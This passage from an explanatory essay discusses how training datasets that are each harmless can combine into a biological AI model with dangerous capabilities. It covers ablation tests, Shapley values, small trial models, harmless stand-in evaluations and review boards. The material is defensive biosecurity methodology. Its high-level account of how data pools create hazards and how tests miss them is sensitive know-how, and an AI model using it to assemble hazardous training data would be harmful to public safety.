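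The result is less reassuring for a pool than for single tables. Where several tables were similar, the intruders received only one or two of them, so they had less chance of learning something by comparison. They also had only half a day and no AI agent.

Even so, an attempt can be more convincing than an argument. In 2011, the High Court in London ruled against the Department of Health, which had withheld small counts from its abortion statistics. According to Tudor and colleagues, the department lost largely because it had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the patients. The American judges who heard mosaic claims rarely had such evidence either.

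A reviewer could adapt the test to protect a site or a programme. An outsider would receive the cave, mould and inspection datasets and try to work out how the dairy makes its cheese. An official who knows the method would then mark the answer. If the outsider failed, that would show only that this person could not do it in the time available. A person is also unlikely to notice a faint pattern spread across millions of records, or to discover what skill a model would gain from them, so the reviewer eventually has to test a trained model.

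### Training with and without each source

Researchers call it *ablation* when they train a model again without one source to see what that source contributed. The experiments that excluded viral proteins were ablations, but finding an interaction takes more than one comparison. Suppose a developer has a base model and two invented sources, A and B, and officials have set the danger threshold at 40:

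| Data added to the base model | Danger score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A | 25 |
| B | 24 |
| A and B | 55 |

A reviewer who tests A alone finds that it adds 5 points, leaving the score 15 points below the threshold, and approves it. Another reviewer finds that B adds 4 points and approves that too. Adding both gains to the starting score predicts 29 for the pool, also well below the threshold. But a model trained on the pool scores 55, so the interaction is 55 − 29 = 26 points. More careful testing of A alone would not have found this, because the interaction occurs only when a model is trained on both datasets.

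Ten sources make 1,024 possible pools, including the one with no added data, and 45 pairs. Fortunately, a developer can learn a lot from a few of them:

| Models to train and test | With 10 sources | With 20 sources |
|---|---|---|
| The full pool | 1 | 1 |
| The full pool, and the pool without each source in turn | 11 | 21 |
| The base model, each source alone, and every pair | 56 | 211 |
| Every possible pool | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

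If the full pool crosses the threshold, training ten more models, each leaving out one source, may be enough to find the cause. When A and B are responsible and the other eight sources add nothing, the score falls to 24 without A and to 25 without B, but stays at 55 when any other source is missing.

This shortcut fails when sources duplicate each other. If C contains the same measurements as A, removing A changes nothing, because the model can learn them from C. If B also has a duplicate, the model will still score 55 whichever single source the developer removes. The developer can use the list of overlaps to remove duplicate sources together. Testing every pair of sources on its own would find A and B despite their duplicates, but it would miss a hazard that needs three different sources.

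Chance also affects the scores, because training twice on the same data in a different order produces slightly different models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 language models to study how developers choose data. For some datasets, repeated runs of the largest models varied by a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of up to 2 percentage points. An interaction combines four scores, so if each had an independent error of that size, the interaction's typical error would be

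√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points

An interaction of 26 would still be obvious, but the developer would have to train each version several times to be confident about an interaction of 5.

### Sharing out the blame

*Data attribution* methods estimate how much each part of the training data contributed to a model's behaviour, usually without retraining the model for each part. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) describes a version in which each training example has a fixed weight, and the sum of these weights predicts the model's error on a test question.

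The predictions are still weak. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was at most about 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Khaddaj and colleagues blame both the current methods and the randomness of training.

Even with perfect estimates, the method would have trouble with an interaction because it assumes that contributions are additive. Weights of 5 for A and 4 for B fit the first three scores in the example but predict 29 for the pool. The least-squares fit misses each of the four scores by 6.5 points. Attribution may still help a developer decide which sources to remove first after a pool fails a test.

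*Shapley values* take combinations into account. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which a developer could add the sources. With two sources, there are only two orders:

| Order | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|
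| A first, then B | 25 − 20 = 5 | 55 − 25 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 55 − 24 = 31 | 24 − 20 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18 | 17 |

The two values add up to 35, the pool's whole gain over the base model. This is a reasonable way to divide the gain between A and B, but the averaging hides their interaction. If A alone had scored 38 and B alone 37, the pool could have scored the same 55 without any interaction, and the Shapley values would still have been 18 and 17. The reviewer learns more from the separate rows, which show that A contributes 5 points in one order and 31 in the other.

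Shapley values also take a lot of computation. For ten sources, an exact calculation requires the scores of all 1,024 possible pools. A developer can instead estimate the values from a random sample of the more than 3.6 million possible orders of the sources, but that still requires training many models.

### Small trial models

Training a large model even eleven times may be too expensive, so a developer could use small trial models instead. AI companies already choose training data this way, and researchers have studied how well it works.

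In tests by Magnusson and colleagues, the better of two text collections for models with 150 million adjustable numbers was also the better one for a model with 1 billion about 80% of the time. Some skills were predictable from much smaller models, while others were hard to predict at any size. Khaddaj and colleagues compared small models with a model of 760 million adjustable numbers across ten training sets. The results of models trained with 175 times less computing power generally tracked the large model's closely, sometimes even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The results of the smallest models, trained with 370 times less, tracked the large model's well on only four of six tasks.

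A small model's error on a task may fall before its answers improve, so it can give useful information about a task it can't do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses this by measuring how well a model predicts each next word or word fragment in an expert's written solution. The method ranked 25 text collections as well as direct testing did, using roughly 10,000 times less computing power. It could provide an early warning of a dangerous capability, but somebody would first have to write out the dangerous solution.

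A trial model's results depend on how a developer trains it. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that slightly increasing the *learning rate*, which controls how far each correction moves the weights, could change which of two datasets looked better. They recommend a very low rate for trials. At such a rate, a small model's ranking of 23 datasets closely matched the ranking from a larger model that they had tuned separately for each dataset.

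A ranking can also order most pairs of datasets correctly and still make the mistake that matters most. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) points out that 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so a ranking that puts the worst dataset first but is otherwise perfect gets only 24 pairs wrong. Its accuracy is 92%, higher than any of the small model sizes in DataDecide achieved. A trial could likewise rank the most dangerous of 25 pools as the safest and still be 92% accurate.

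A reviewer also needs to know whether the full-size model will score above 40, which a ranking can't show. Researchers disagree about how predictable such scores are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of the cases they examined. But when they and other researchers later trained a neural network to forecast performance, its average error across 66 tasks was about 2% (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also reports predictable trends in models with only a few million adjustable numbers, if researchers tune the models rigorously, but advises care in extending those trends to larger models.

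The main danger is that what a model learns can change suddenly as the mixture of training data changes. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, but got 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 20% of the mixture, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

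Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model stores whatever reduces its total error most, so web text can fill a small model before the biographies become worth storing, while a larger model has room for both. A small trial could therefore miss a fact that the full-size model will learn, and a model may learn the contents of a source that seemed harmless in a huge pool when someone later fine-tunes it on that source alone. However, the team could use the model's size to predict where the change would occur, so trials at several sizes may give some warning.

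None of these studies was designed to test whether small and large models show the same interaction between two sources. The viral protein experiments are a reason for caution, because the missing data barely affected mutation rankings in the smallest model. If a small trial model scores above the threshold, the developer has good reason to stop. A low score is a much weaker reason to continue, especially if scores rise with model size.

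### Harmless stand-ins

Testing a biological model can itself be dangerous. Scientists usually have to make the model's design in a laboratory to confirm that it works, which would risk an accident if the design were harmful. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the same skill on a harmless task.

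A stand-in task may be easier or harder than the real task it represents. For example, nobody can yet convert a score on Evo 2's mutation tests into a measure of the ability to cause harm. A reviewer should therefore set a stand-in's threshold cautiously and check the result with more than one task.

Stand-ins are easier to make when the hazard is disclosure. Before training, the developer could invent a second dairy and plant one clue to its recipe in each of the three sources, written like the real records. If the trained model can give the invented recipe, it can probably combine real clues of the same kind, and no real secret is revealed by the test. Failure is less informative than success, because real facts may appear more often than the planted clues. The developer would also need to record which entries were planted so that nobody mistakes them for real data.

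Publishing a test can draw attention to the hazard it measures. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks relevant to security, reports that models already match or exceed experts on some tasks. The paper acknowledges this risk and omits one prompt, but concludes that publishing the rest would do more good than harm. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two example tests and restricts access to the full set of 107.

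Keeping the questions private also makes the scores more reliable. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can seem more capable than it is when test questions resemble its training data. If source B contained the answers, adding it could raise the score sharply even if the model had gained no skill.

However, outsiders can't check a secret test. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system for developers and governments to share their tests. Chan and colleagues describe a cryptographic method, the *zero-knowledge proof*, that could let a developer prove that a particular model got a particular score without revealing its weights or training data. But the method would be expensive for large biological models, and it can't prove that a model has no dangerous abilities.

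### Is testing the finished model enough?

Pannu and colleagues want developers to evaluate biological models before deployment, starting with abilities that could enable the worst harms, such as pandemics in people, animals or plants. The tests would measure a model's abilities rather than its coverage of pathogens on an official list, because a list can miss new dangers and give false reassurance. Developers would set thresholds in advance and decide what to do if a model crossed them. Chan and colleagues would also test how a model performs after someone has fine-tuned it for misuse.

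A developer could argue that these tests make reviewing the pool unnecessary, because the danger matters only if the finished model has it. Testing that model covers all its sources together, including the foundation model's earlier data. The developer would need to test only one model instead of 1,024, and nobody would have to restrict a harmless dataset over a theoretical risk. Pannu and colleagues don't go this far, since they also call for governance of data as governments fund more of it.

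The argument is right about efficiency, since in the worked example a single test of the finished model would find the score of 55 that separate reviews of A and B missed. But by the time the result arrives, the owners of A and B may have published their data, and another developer could train a similar model even if this one stays private. If the weights are also public, the test can only reveal what people already have. Pannu and colleagues note that academic norms and incentives favour releasing weights openly. Officials could require testing before developers release weights, but only an earlier review can prevent the release of the data.

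That reply is much weaker if every source was public before anyone thought of pooling them. A review of the pool would then also come too late, and testing the model would be the most useful remaining step. The early checks are most valuable when someone still controls at least one source, as with the veterans' health records in the Genesis Mission.

Expert reviews of the pool before training can also improve the tests afterward. Evaluators find only the abilities and facts they look for, and a model may fail a test because they worded the question badly. If experts have already raised a specific concern, evaluators know to test for it.

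### Turning a score into a decision

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had done much more to evaluate the biological risks of AI than to develop practical ways of reducing them. A score of 55 against a threshold of 40 shows that something should change, but it doesn't show whether the developer should drop a source, make its data less precise, or limit access to the model.

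The choice depends partly on what people can do already. Suppose someone with a search engine and the best public model scores 52 on the same test. If the new model raises that to 55, withholding it would achieve little. If the person scores only 22 without the new model, it adds 33 points and the case for restricting it is strong. But this comparison shouldn't replace the threshold. If each new model added only 3 points, eleven releases could raise the public score from 22 to 55, even though each release seemed justified on its own.

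In the example, dropping either A or B brings the score well below 40. Their Shapley values are almost equal, so they are a poor guide to which source to drop. It would be better to keep the one that contributes more to the research. The developer might also find that rounding the locations in one source removes the hazard while preserving most of the source's value, but would have to train and test again to be sure.

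Neither the developer nor the sources' owners are ideal judges, because the developer wants to release the model and each owner would prefer that the other's data be removed. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a neutral board, deadlines and appeals for pathogen data, and these could work for pools too. If Congress is slow to act, they would have funding agencies such as NIH write the first rules.

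An appeal would be unusual because the owner of dataset A could truthfully show that A is harmless alone. Whoever hears the appeal would need the results for all four models, and some of those results might be secret. An independent panel with security clearance could examine them and publish at least the scores and the reason for its decision.

A decision about a pool can also go out of date. The ICO advises organisations to reassess the risk when new datasets make linkage easier, when new people get access, or when someone combines the data with other datasets. In its example, a researcher asks a public authority for the same kind of statistics about a programme every year. The authority grants the first three requests but refuses the fourth because, by then, the programme has fewer participants, a news event has made people curious about them, and more information about them is public.

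Adding an eleventh source to a pool of ten doubles the number of possible pools to 2,048 and creates ten new pairs, but the developer can still start by training one new model. If its score jumps, comparing it with the previous model shows that the new source is involved, and retraining without each older source in turn may show which of them it combined with. These comparisons are much easier if the developer has kept the earlier model, its test results and a record of its data. A team that fine-tunes someone else's foundation model may have to ask for them.
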